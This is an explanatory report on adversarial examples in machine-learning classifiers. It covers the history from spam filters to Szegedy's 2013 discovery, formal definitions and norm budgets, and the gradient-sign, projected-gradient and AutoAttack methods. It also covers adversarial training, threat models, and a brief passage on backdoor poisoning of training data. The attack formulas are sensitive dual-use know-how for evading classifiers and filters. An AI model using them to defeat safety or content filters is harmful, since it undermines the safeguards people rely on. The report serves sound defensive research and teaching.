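# Adversarial examples in neural networks: what they are, and how adversarial robustness differs from robustness to outliers

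## How classifiers are trained and tested, and how adversarial examples were found

An adversarial example, also called an adversarial sample, is an input that an attacker designs to make a trained machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, the attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a neural network that had recognised the picture now gives a wrong answer. Spam worded to get past a filter is an older example. This report uses the term in this broad sense, but many researchers reserve it for small changes to inputs the model had handled correctly. Some doubt that these mistakes differ in kind from the ones a model makes anyway.

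### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. Stanford's vision course CS231n (2025) starts with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten classes, so the classifier takes in 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores. It computes the scores from the input using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters.

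In lecture slides at Georgia Tech, Batra classifies a picture of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, as a cat, dog or ship. The classifier is linear. Each class has one weight per pixel, and its score is the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score is between the two, so the classifier outputs "dog". A neural network computes sums like these in many layers, with a simple nonlinear step between layers.

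Training means finding weights that give a low loss, a number that is small when the scores favour the correct class and large when they favour a wrong one. In lecture notes from MIT, the task is to minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ, where θ stands for all the weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. In practice, the training program minimises the loss over a whole training set of labelled examples. It computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

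Anyone who has the model can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives how the scores change as each pixel changes. In Batra's example, the gradient of the cat score is the row of cat weights. Adding one unit of brightness to the fourth pixel raises the cat score by 2.0 and leaves the dog score unchanged, because the dog weight for that pixel is zero. An attacker who wanted the model to answer "cat" would start with that pixel. The standard attacks on neural networks use the same idea, changing the input to raise the loss that training lowered by changing the weights.

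### Test accuracy and the assumption behind it

A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new examples, because its weights were fitted to the training set. Practitioners therefore hold back a test set of labelled examples that are not used in training, and report test accuracy, the share of those examples that the model classifies correctly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the classifier no longer changes when it is tested, so measuring its error means estimating an average from a random sample. Error on the training set is in general a biased estimate of error on new examples.

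The estimate is good only for inputs that come from the same source as the test set. The usual assumption is that all examples, in training and in testing, are independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d." Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, explains that "identically" means the same probability distribution generates every example, and "independently" means no draw depends on any other. Either condition can fail without anyone intending it. In a set of *Lecture notes* (2026) on learning theory, pictures of toads in a collection of cats and dogs violate identical distribution, and duplicate pictures violate independence. Change over time can also break the assumption. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of a set of car photographs spanning several decades, over which the cars themselves changed.

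An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and can do so by choosing unusual inputs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with a stop sign that other researchers altered to make a vision model misread it. In most research, the distribution the attacker creates stays close to the training distribution, because the attacker starts with an ordinary example and modifies it slightly.

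The attacker can also send one successful input repeatedly, which breaks independence without requiring an unusual input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack" in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that an ordinary example will be misclassified. In the 2019 article, Goodfellow adds the repetition and calculates its effect. If a classifier errs on a fraction r of ordinary inputs, an attacker needs on average 1/r tries to find a mistake. For a classifier with 2% error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images, that is 50 tries. If the attacker has 10,000 tries and uses the remaining 9,950 to repeat the mistake, the error rate rises to about 99.5%, because a fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same input every time. With m tries in all, the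 rate is (m − 1/r)/m, which approaches 100% as m grows, for any r above zero. Holding it to 5% over 10,000 tries would require an ordinary error rate of roughly one in ten thousand.

How realistic this is depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed try. Goodfellow compares a guarded entrance that uses face recognition with a detector of faked images. Someone who keeps turning up at the entrance in different trick glasses will probably be arrested, unless they can buy a copy of the system and experiment at home. The image detector is much more exposed, because an attacker can upload fakes from anonymous accounts until one passes, then spread that one everywhere as an image the detector has approved. A detector that is right 99% of the time on random samples could be close to useless against such an attacker.

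Adversarial examples are inputs crafted to fool a trained model at test time, and they leave the model itself unchanged. Poisoning attacks instead alter the training data so that the model learns something wrong. To distinguish the two, Biggio and Roli (2017) call attacks on a trained model's inputs "evasion" in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade and more. In one kind of poisoning, the attacker plants a backdoor so that the trained model, for example, misreads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a chosen mark. Gilmer and colleagues add that poisoning only makes sense against a system that learns, whereas a crafted input can also fool a hand-written program or a person, as camouflage does.

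### Measuring the size of a change

Two measures of how small a change is are in common use. Suppose an attacker changes a grey picture of three pixels from brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80. The difference between the two pictures is the perturbation, δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, ignoring the sign, which is 0.04. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.

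The ℓ2 norm grows with the number of pixels changed, even when the ℓ∞ norm stays the same. If the attacker moves all three pixels by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.04 but the ℓ2 norm rises to about 0.07. If the attacker moves all 3,072 numbers of a small colour photograph by 0.04, the ℓ2 norm is about 2.2 and the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.04. Researchers usually fix a budget, written ε, which is the largest norm they allow the attacker. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.04. According to Biggio and Roli, attacks under either norm tend to alter all the pixels a little, which looks like a faint blur. Attacks under the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all the changes with signs ignored, alter a few pixels a lot and look more like specks of salt and pepper.

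### From spam filters to neural networks

People were defeating classifiers well before anyone tried it on neural networks for photographs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers got around email filters that weigh the words in a message as evidence for or against spam. The filters worked well at first, but then spammers began to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. After each fix to the filters, spammers found new tricks.

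Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game with costs. Each change to a message costs the spammer something, and a message that gets through earns something. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the filter's threshold, and leaves the message alone if those changes would cost more than they earn. Dalvi and colleagues also explained that methods for data that drift over time would not be enough, because those methods do not account for data that change in response to the classifier, as spam did.

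They assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it.

Linear filters were known to be weak, and researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would do better. Biggio and Roli cite some evidence for this from a 2013 study by Šrndić and Laskov of a detector for malicious PDF files. The study's most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files against a nonlinear classifier. But that strategy was not designed for nonlinear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence that they could resist a better one.

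The better one came the same year, when Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their method starts from a malicious input and follows the gradient, changing the input step by step in whichever direction most lowers the classifier's "malicious" score. It stops at a set distance from the start. They tried it on PDF detectors that count keywords in a file, and allowed the attacker only to add keywords, since removing parts of a PDF can corrupt it. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks were harder to evade with the plain method because, far from the boundary between the classes, their score was so flat that the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the attack got past the networks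 too. They also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7, although the result looked only faintly like a 7.

### The discovery of 2013

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described a similar method in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to see what networks had learned, not studying security, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's classification. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly.

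The procedure was as follows. Take a correctly classified image and pick a wrong label. Search for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network give that label, while every pixel stays within its legal range. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues used a gradient-based optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of two things, the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. (Later work turned the search into a formal definition and found a much faster one-step attack.)

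The method worked on every network and image tested in "Intriguing properties of neural networks". The paper shows randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects in photographs, labelled correctly at first but labelled "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. The average change across 64 such examples was about 0.0065 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

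The networks were much less sensitive to random noise than to adversarial perturbations, so the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. One small network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on them. Even when noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

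Many of the same adversarial examples fooled networks trained on separate sets of images. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Test images altered to fool a network trained on the first half fooled a network of the same design trained on the second half 5.9% of the time, modestly more than the 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the rates were 43% for the altered images and 2.7% for noise.

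Researchers disagree about who found adversarial examples first. Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with deep networks, and the dates support their objection, since spam researchers had been studying adversarial examples for about a decade by 2013. Papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credit Szegedy and colleagues only with first observing adversarial examples in which the change is too small to see. Their 2013 paper also introduced the name. Goodfellow, one of its authors, recalls in his 2018 lecture that he coined the term while helping to write the paper.

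Adversarial examples caused a stir largely because of when they were found. Until about 2013, Goodfellow notes, classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary data that few people were interested in one more kind. Then machines began to match human scores on several benchmarks. A chart in Mądry and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness* places the human error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, between the 2014 and 2015 results. A classifier that accurate seemed to have learned what a dog looks like, so a change no person could see should not have affected its answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy inferred that even classifiers with excellent test results were not learning the concepts that make a label correct.

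Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that inputs which look just like ordinary ones could confuse a network that generalises well. They guessed that such inputs might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every point on the number line. They said they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

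## Adversarial examples as small changes that turn a right answer wrong

Much research still uses "adversarial example" only in its original, narrow sense, for small changes that turn a right answer wrong. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) do so explicitly in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, and this section uses the term the same way. Earlier research on spam did not require the changes to be small. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that a spammer in the older papers could rewrite every character of an email, while the later literature would allow changes to perhaps a few.

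### The formal definition

Let f be a classifier, x a clean input and y its correct label. An adversarial example for x is an input x' = x + δ that meets three conditions:

- f(x) = y, so the model was right at first;
- f(x') ≠ y, so the model is now wrong;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the perturbation is within the budget, and x' is still a legal image.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses essentially this definition. The points within distance ε of x make up the norm ball around x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this ball is a box, because each pixel's value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

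The ball around an input may contain many adversarial examples or none. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, treat these examples as a set and call the input certified robust if the set is empty. There are too many points in the ball to check this by trying each one. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of neighbours of one small image of a handwritten digit at over 10^200.

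The definition fixes the budget and asks whether any allowed change causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues had asked for the smallest change that does. Writing L for the loss, the two searches are:

- fixed budget: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- smallest change: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Finding the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an input also shows whether the model withstands changes within any given budget ε. If the smallest harmful change to a picture has size 0.02, the model holds at a budget of 0.01 and fails at 0.03. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this to plot, for each model, the share of inputs it still gets right as ε grows from zero. The curves of two models can cross, so which model is better can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from its usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 models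 moved at least five places in the ranking under the ℓ2 norm.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker needs a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door guarded by face recognition, who gets in only if the system mistakes them for someone with access. Zhang and Evans make a similar point about malware, where classifying a malicious program as harmless does far more harm than the reverse. They train models with a table that sets how heavily to penalise each possible confusion.

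A targeted attack can reach its target without causing an error. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case in an earlier attack on a translation program. The attacker wanted the German words "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") to appear in the output, and got them by putting "dog" and "sit" into the English sentence, where the program translated those words correctly.

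### Which answer counts as wrong

To call f(x') wrong, one has to compare it with something. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what that something is. With c(x) for the true label of x, they are:

| Compared with | Condition | Name |
|---|---|---|
| the model's old answer | f(x') ≠ f(x) | prediction change |
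| the old true label | f(x') ≠ c(x) | corrupted instance |
| the true label of the new input | f(x') ≠ c(x') | error region |

All three criteria give the same result if the model was right at x and the true label is the same at x and x'. Both conditions hold when an attacker makes invisible changes to a photograph of a dog that the model had recognised correctly. But if the attacker adds enough ink to a 3 to make it an 8, and the model correctly answers "8", the answer still counts as an error under the first two criteria. A classifier that never makes a mistake could therefore look fragile under either of them.

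Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, consider two points that lie closer together than ε and have different true labels. Any classifier that gets both right must change its answer somewhere between them, and the usual definition then penalises it for being correct. They argue that this explains some reported conflicts between accuracy and robustness. Their definition requires the true label to stay the same, as judged by a reference classifier such as human vision.

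The criteria can also give very different numbers, as Diochnos and colleagues proved for simple yes-or-no rules. Suppose an input is a row of on-off switches set at random, and the true answer is "yes" when two particular switches are both on. A model has learned to answer "yes" only when twenty switches, including those two, are all on. On average ten of the twenty are off, so changing the model's answer takes about ten flips. Making the model wrong takes only about one flip on average, because once the two switches that matter are on, the true answer is "yes" and the model still answers "no". Making the model's answer differ from the original input's true label takes about eight flips on average, because the model is already wrong on roughly a quarter of inputs and those need no flips.

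Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region criterion because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a real mistake. It is hard to apply in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains, the perturbed points usually have no labels to compare the model's answers with. That paper instead uses the original point's true label, which comes with the dataset. Most experiments do the same, assuming that the perturbation has not changed the label.

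Researchers also disagree about how to treat inputs that the model gets wrong without any perturbation. According to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), a perturbation of zero is already adversarial for such an input. Suggala and colleagues would call the same mistake an ordinary classification error and exclude it from the adversarial risk. Either way, the input counts as a failure in robust accuracy, the usual score.

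Mu and Lim ask whether an input that nobody altered can be an adversarial example. Suppose the model misclassifies x, which came straight from the data, but correctly classifies a neighbour x' within distance ε. Then x fits the definition, because it is a point near x' with a wrong answer. Mu and Lim keep the definition despite this ambiguity. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't determine whether x is adversarial. Under the narrow definition, that depends on which picture one started from.

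### The gradient-sign method

The most familiar adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one backward pass through the network, whereas the 2013 search needed a long optimisation. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes an example in which GoogLeNet labelled an image of a panda "gibbon" after the perturbation was added. In that example ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image on the scale that GoogLeNet uses.

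Such tiny changes can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. For example, a linear classifier for 32-by-32 colour pictures has 3,072 inputs. If every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, an attacker can lower the score by moving each input by 0.01, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and together they lower it by 0.0005 × 3,072 = 1.54. An input that had scored +1 would then score −0.54, on the other side of the boundary.

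If the attacker chose the directions at random, most contributions would cancel. The typical shift would be 0.0005 × √3,072, or about 0.03, which is roughly 1/55 of the worst case. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise so much less harmful than adversarial perturbations.

In general, with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn. This shift grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. With the same weights, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels would give a shift of about 75.

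The 2014 paper argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because designers build them that way to make training easier. Its experiments fit that account. With ε at 0.25, the one-step attack made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For a linear model, the attack finds the exact worst case. When one such model only had to tell 3s from 7s, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

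A network's weights, as well as its number of inputs, affect how easily small changes mislead it. Tanay and colleagues took a network with 3,072 inputs that read house numbers in street photographs, and altered its first layer so that it responded strongly to patterns that hardly vary in real pictures. Its test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

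### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The gradient-sign method treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line all the way to the edge of the box. When the loss curves, the single step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm, Π clips each pixel's change to the range [−ε, ε]. The attacker can repeat the procedure from different random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

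Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the attack's starting point matters. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. It ended at many different points, but the losses there were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that a few isolated points with higher loss might exist.

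They used the attack to train models as well. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on clean inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst input in each ball:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which the training program runs on each batch of images using the current weights. The program then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their original labels. It has to keep making new adversarial examples because the old ones were fitted to weights that have since changed.

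*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already done this with the one-step attack. Training a digit network on its own gradient-sign examples lowered its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control, a network trained on images with every pixel moved up or down by ε at random still got 86.2% of gradient-sign examples wrong. Random changes hardly ever come near the worst case, so the network learned little from them.

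Goodfellow later noted that attacks using more computation could break that model. Mądry and colleagues trained against the many-step attack instead, and their networks correctly classified over 89% of digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that such training needs considerably larger networks than ordinary training.

If the inner maximum were small for every input, no allowed perturbation could fool the model, whatever method the attacker used. Mądry and colleagues saw this guarantee as the main attraction of the min-max form. But training a neural network only estimates the maximum, using an attack that may miss the worst perturbation. The guarantee also covers only perturbations within the ball.

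### The case for the definition

Researchers study such a restricted attacker mainly because they need to know the right answer. To test a model on an arbitrary image, someone has to decide what the image shows, and Goodfellow points out that asking people is slow and expensive. Within a small enough ball around a clean image, that image's label still applies, so one labelled photograph supplies a vast number of labelled test inputs. The 2014 paper compares adversarial training to having a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

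On this view, the budget ε is meant to preserve the label, whether or not a person can see the change. Goodfellow wants ε to be as large as possible without changing the image's true class, so that the test covers as much of the space of images as it can. He calls it a "common misconception" that the aim is to keep perturbations imperceptible.

His choice of norm follows from the same idea. He searched a collection of handwritten digits for the closest pairs showing different digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. Under the ℓ2 norm, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. A 4 covered in random noise was 4.8 away from the clean 4, though still clearly a 4. An ℓ2 ball big enough to hold the noisy 4 could therefore also hold a 9. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart and the noisy 4 was only 0.3 from the original, so a ball could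 hold the noisy 4 without also holding a different digit.

Tanay and colleagues call the choice of norm arbitrary because neither norm measures how different two pictures look to a person. This objection is weaker if the norm is meant to determine when a changed input should keep the original's label, since one can then check which norm does that better. The answer depends on the task. For malware, Goodfellow suggests considering changes to a program that preserve what it does.

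Once the labels are settled, anyone can measure success by counting errors. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with attacks on language models, where the attacker wants a "harmful" response but there is no formal definition of harm to test against and no agreed limit on what the attacker may type. The older problem had a clear goal and limit, yet they still describe it as largely unsolved. Small changes are a useful test because a defence that fails when the attacker may only alter pixels slightly is unlikely to do better when the attacker may do anything. Passing that test would not be enough, however, and Goodfellow describes norm balls as tools for basic research that do not model real attacks.

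All of this depends on the copied label being correct, which it sometimes isn't. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a sentence on the border between two sentiments, where a small edit can change the correct answer. The same can happen with images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports inputs inside the ball whose true label had changed, but classifiers trained to resist small perturbations still gave the old answer. This is the opposite kind of mistake, because the model fails to respond to a change that matters.

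*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that the two kinds of mistake trade off when the ball is so large that the true label changes inside it. A model trained to give one answer across such a ball will be wrong wherever the label has changed. The 2019 paper advises researchers to set the radius carefully and to consult people when the true label is unclear. Consulting people brings back some of the human labelling that the ball was meant to avoid. Making the ball "as large as the label allows" is also hard to do exactly, because the safe distance varies from image to image while experiments generally use one ε for a whole dataset.

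### Standard budgets and AutoAttack

The common budgets under the ℓ∞ norm are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, each colour value can change by up to 8 in a CIFAR-10 image and up to 4 in an ImageNet image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted these values from earlier work for a public ranking of models, together with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They explain that researchers had chosen the budgets so that no change within them should alter the image's true label.

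RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model gets right under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks. An attack gives an upper bound because it may miss adversarial examples, so a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed perturbation of an image makes the model get it wrong, but this bound is often far too low.

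Croce and Hein found that this had happened often, even with projected gradient descent. Two causes were the fixed step size and the standard loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. When they divided all of one such model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, the attack began to work.

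Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it became the usual one. The RobustBench benchmark excludes some kinds of model that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as those with random elements.

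*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistic because it alters images so strongly that even simple detectors catch almost all of them, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. This is a good reason not to read a RobustBench score as a measure of practical security. The criticism matters less for Goodfellow's purpose, since a model can still give the wrong answer on an image that a detector catches.

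Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not measure how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score may mean that the model is strong or that the attack is weak. They built alternative sets of attacks that search for the smallest change and tested them on 13 models. Their sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the models under the ℓ2 norm and on up to 10 under the ℓ∞ norm.

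## Adversarial examples as any input designed to cause a mistake

This section uses the broad definition from OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), in which Goodfellow and five co-authors described adversarial examples as inputs which "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Unlike the narrow definition, it does not require the input to stay close to a clean original, so it can cover a message that a spammer composes from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues adopted this wording a year later. They require only that an adversary supplied the input.

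### What follows from the wording

Goodfellow acknowledged in 2018 that researchers had no standard definition of adversarial examples. He wanted this one to include inputs that had been changed a lot or not at all. For example, he photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone, and a leading vision model tagged the picture only as "material". His family could tell it was fruit, and their best guess was apple. The model recognised a blurred version as "still life photography", so it could handle pictures of this general kind. He blamed the bag for the mistake. He counts the original photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model.

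The definition also measures mistakes against correct behaviour, not human perception. For photographs, human labels may be the best available guide to what is correct, but people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. Goodfellow would like to see systems that are harder to fool than a person. If human perception defined the truth, this would be impossible, because any system that disagreed with a person would be wrong.

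Finally, the broad definition includes inputs that fail to fool the model. Researchers can therefore test two models on the same thousand adversarial examples and find that one gets 300 wrong and the other 50. Under the narrow definition, an input counts only if the model gets it wrong, so every model has an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples.

### The game between attacker and defender

The definition does not specify what the attacker wants, knows or may do. A threat model specifies these things, and Goodfellow and Gilmer et al. both describe it as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker supplies inputs and the defender usually has to classify each one, though some versions also let the defender give a confidence or refuse to answer. Each player tries to minimize a loss, and one player's loss need not be the other's gain. For example, a defender may want as few errors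 as possible overall, while a targeted attacker benefits only from one particular misclassification.

Gilmer and colleagues assume that the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. They see it as a sign that the game omits something about the system's security if an attacker could reach the same goal more easily without causing such an error.

The attacker may know everything about the model, including its weights ("white box"), or almost nothing ("black box"). Goodfellow complains that researchers use "black box" inconsistently, both for attackers who know only what task the model performs and for those who know the training algorithm or can send test inputs and see the answers. Gilmer and colleagues quote earlier advice that defenders should assume little can stay secret, but that assuming an all-knowing attacker may be too pessimistic. For example, a social media site might ban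 an account after its first forbidden picture, which would leave the attacker few chances to experiment.

The order of moves matters as much as knowledge. Suppose a defender has two models and an attacker has two methods, with these error rates:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 5% |

If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks the model that suits the method and errs on 5% of inputs. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the other method and the error rate is 60%. In general, writing E(f, a) for the error rate of model f against method a,

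max over a of [ min over f of E(f, a) ] ≤ min over f of [ max over a of E(f, a) ]

The left side is the error rate when the attacker moves first, and the right side is the error rate when the defender moves first. The player who moves second can respond to the other's choice, so moving second is never a disadvantage.

An attack method that does not depend on the defender's model produces inputs from some fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. Goodfellow says the defender then usually wins. His example is the CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs. Here the website's designers are the attackers, who choose the distortions first, and the programs that try to read the text are the defenders. Programs have been able to read such text since 2013.

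When the defender moves first, the attacker chooses inputs after studying the model, so the defender has no fixed distribution to train on. If the defender retrains, the attacker can study the new model and choose again. The defender therefore needs a model that withstands methods nobody has tried yet. Goodfellow considers this the main reason the problem remains unsolved. Every strategy OpenAI had tested by 2017 blocked one kind of attack but left another open to an attacker who knew about the defence.

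Researchers have often not stated whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Several researchers proposed detectors that recognise adversarial examples by their statistical traces, which can work if the attacker has to move first. Carlini and Wagner broke many of these detectors with attacks designed after the detectors were known. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this cycle.

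In some settings, attackers and defenders respond to each other repeatedly, and a defence can be useful without being final. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to cope with deliberately misspelled words. The filter made practical sense because spammers were using that trick at the time, although it could still make mistakes. Years later, there is still no perfect spam filter.

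### Five sets of permitted actions

Gilmer and colleagues also sort attackers by the inputs they may submit. They describe five sets of permitted actions:

| Permitted input | Who chooses the starting point | What the attacker must ensure | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Chance | A person cannot tell the input from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Chance | The content survives, such as a particular person's face | Pirated boxing match |
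| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The input looks real to a person | Disguise worn past guards |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | The input carries some payload, such as an advertisement | Image spam |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Stolen phone |

Only the first two sets include a given original from which one could measure a perturbation.

Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid may alter the video to keep a program from matching it to the copyrighted stream. The alterations can be obvious as long as the fight is still worth watching, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping. Someone who posts compromising pictures of another person to harass them also has to preserve the content, since the victim must stay recognisable, but the people who see the pictures are neither helping the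 attacker nor guarding against one.

In the disguise case, a group of people are banned from an area where cameras look for their faces, and they succeed if any one of them gets in. The guards patrolling the area do not know the banned faces, but they check that everyone's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. The group can therefore use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The disguise does not have to resemble its wearer, so its distance from the wearer's own face is irrelevant.

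Image spam is an advertisement sent as a picture so that filters that read text will miss it. The spammer makes the picture from scratch, and the picture only has to deliver the advertisement. Malicious software similarly has to do its damage, and Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that its makers would make only small edits to a randomly chosen program.

A thief wants to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition. Nobody is watching, so the input does not have to look like anything in particular. The thief must present something physical to the phone's sensors, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such practical limits separately because any of the five sets can have them.

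A model can do well against one set of attacker actions and fail completely against a wider one. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Other researchers had tried many times to break it within that limit, without success. Its accuracy was 0% against an attacker who could alter the background freely but had to leave the digit readable. These changes were so large that a norm ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. Better defences within norm balls are therefore unlikely to stop such an attacker.

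But the wider sets are harder to test, because no formula determines whether a change has preserved the content. In a blog post on the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, one reader argued that such a formula would have to capture which inputs a human treats as equivalent for the task. Working that out might be as hard as building the correct classifier. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that some of the best measures of similarity between images rely on neural networks, and researchers would be using them to test how robust neural networks are.

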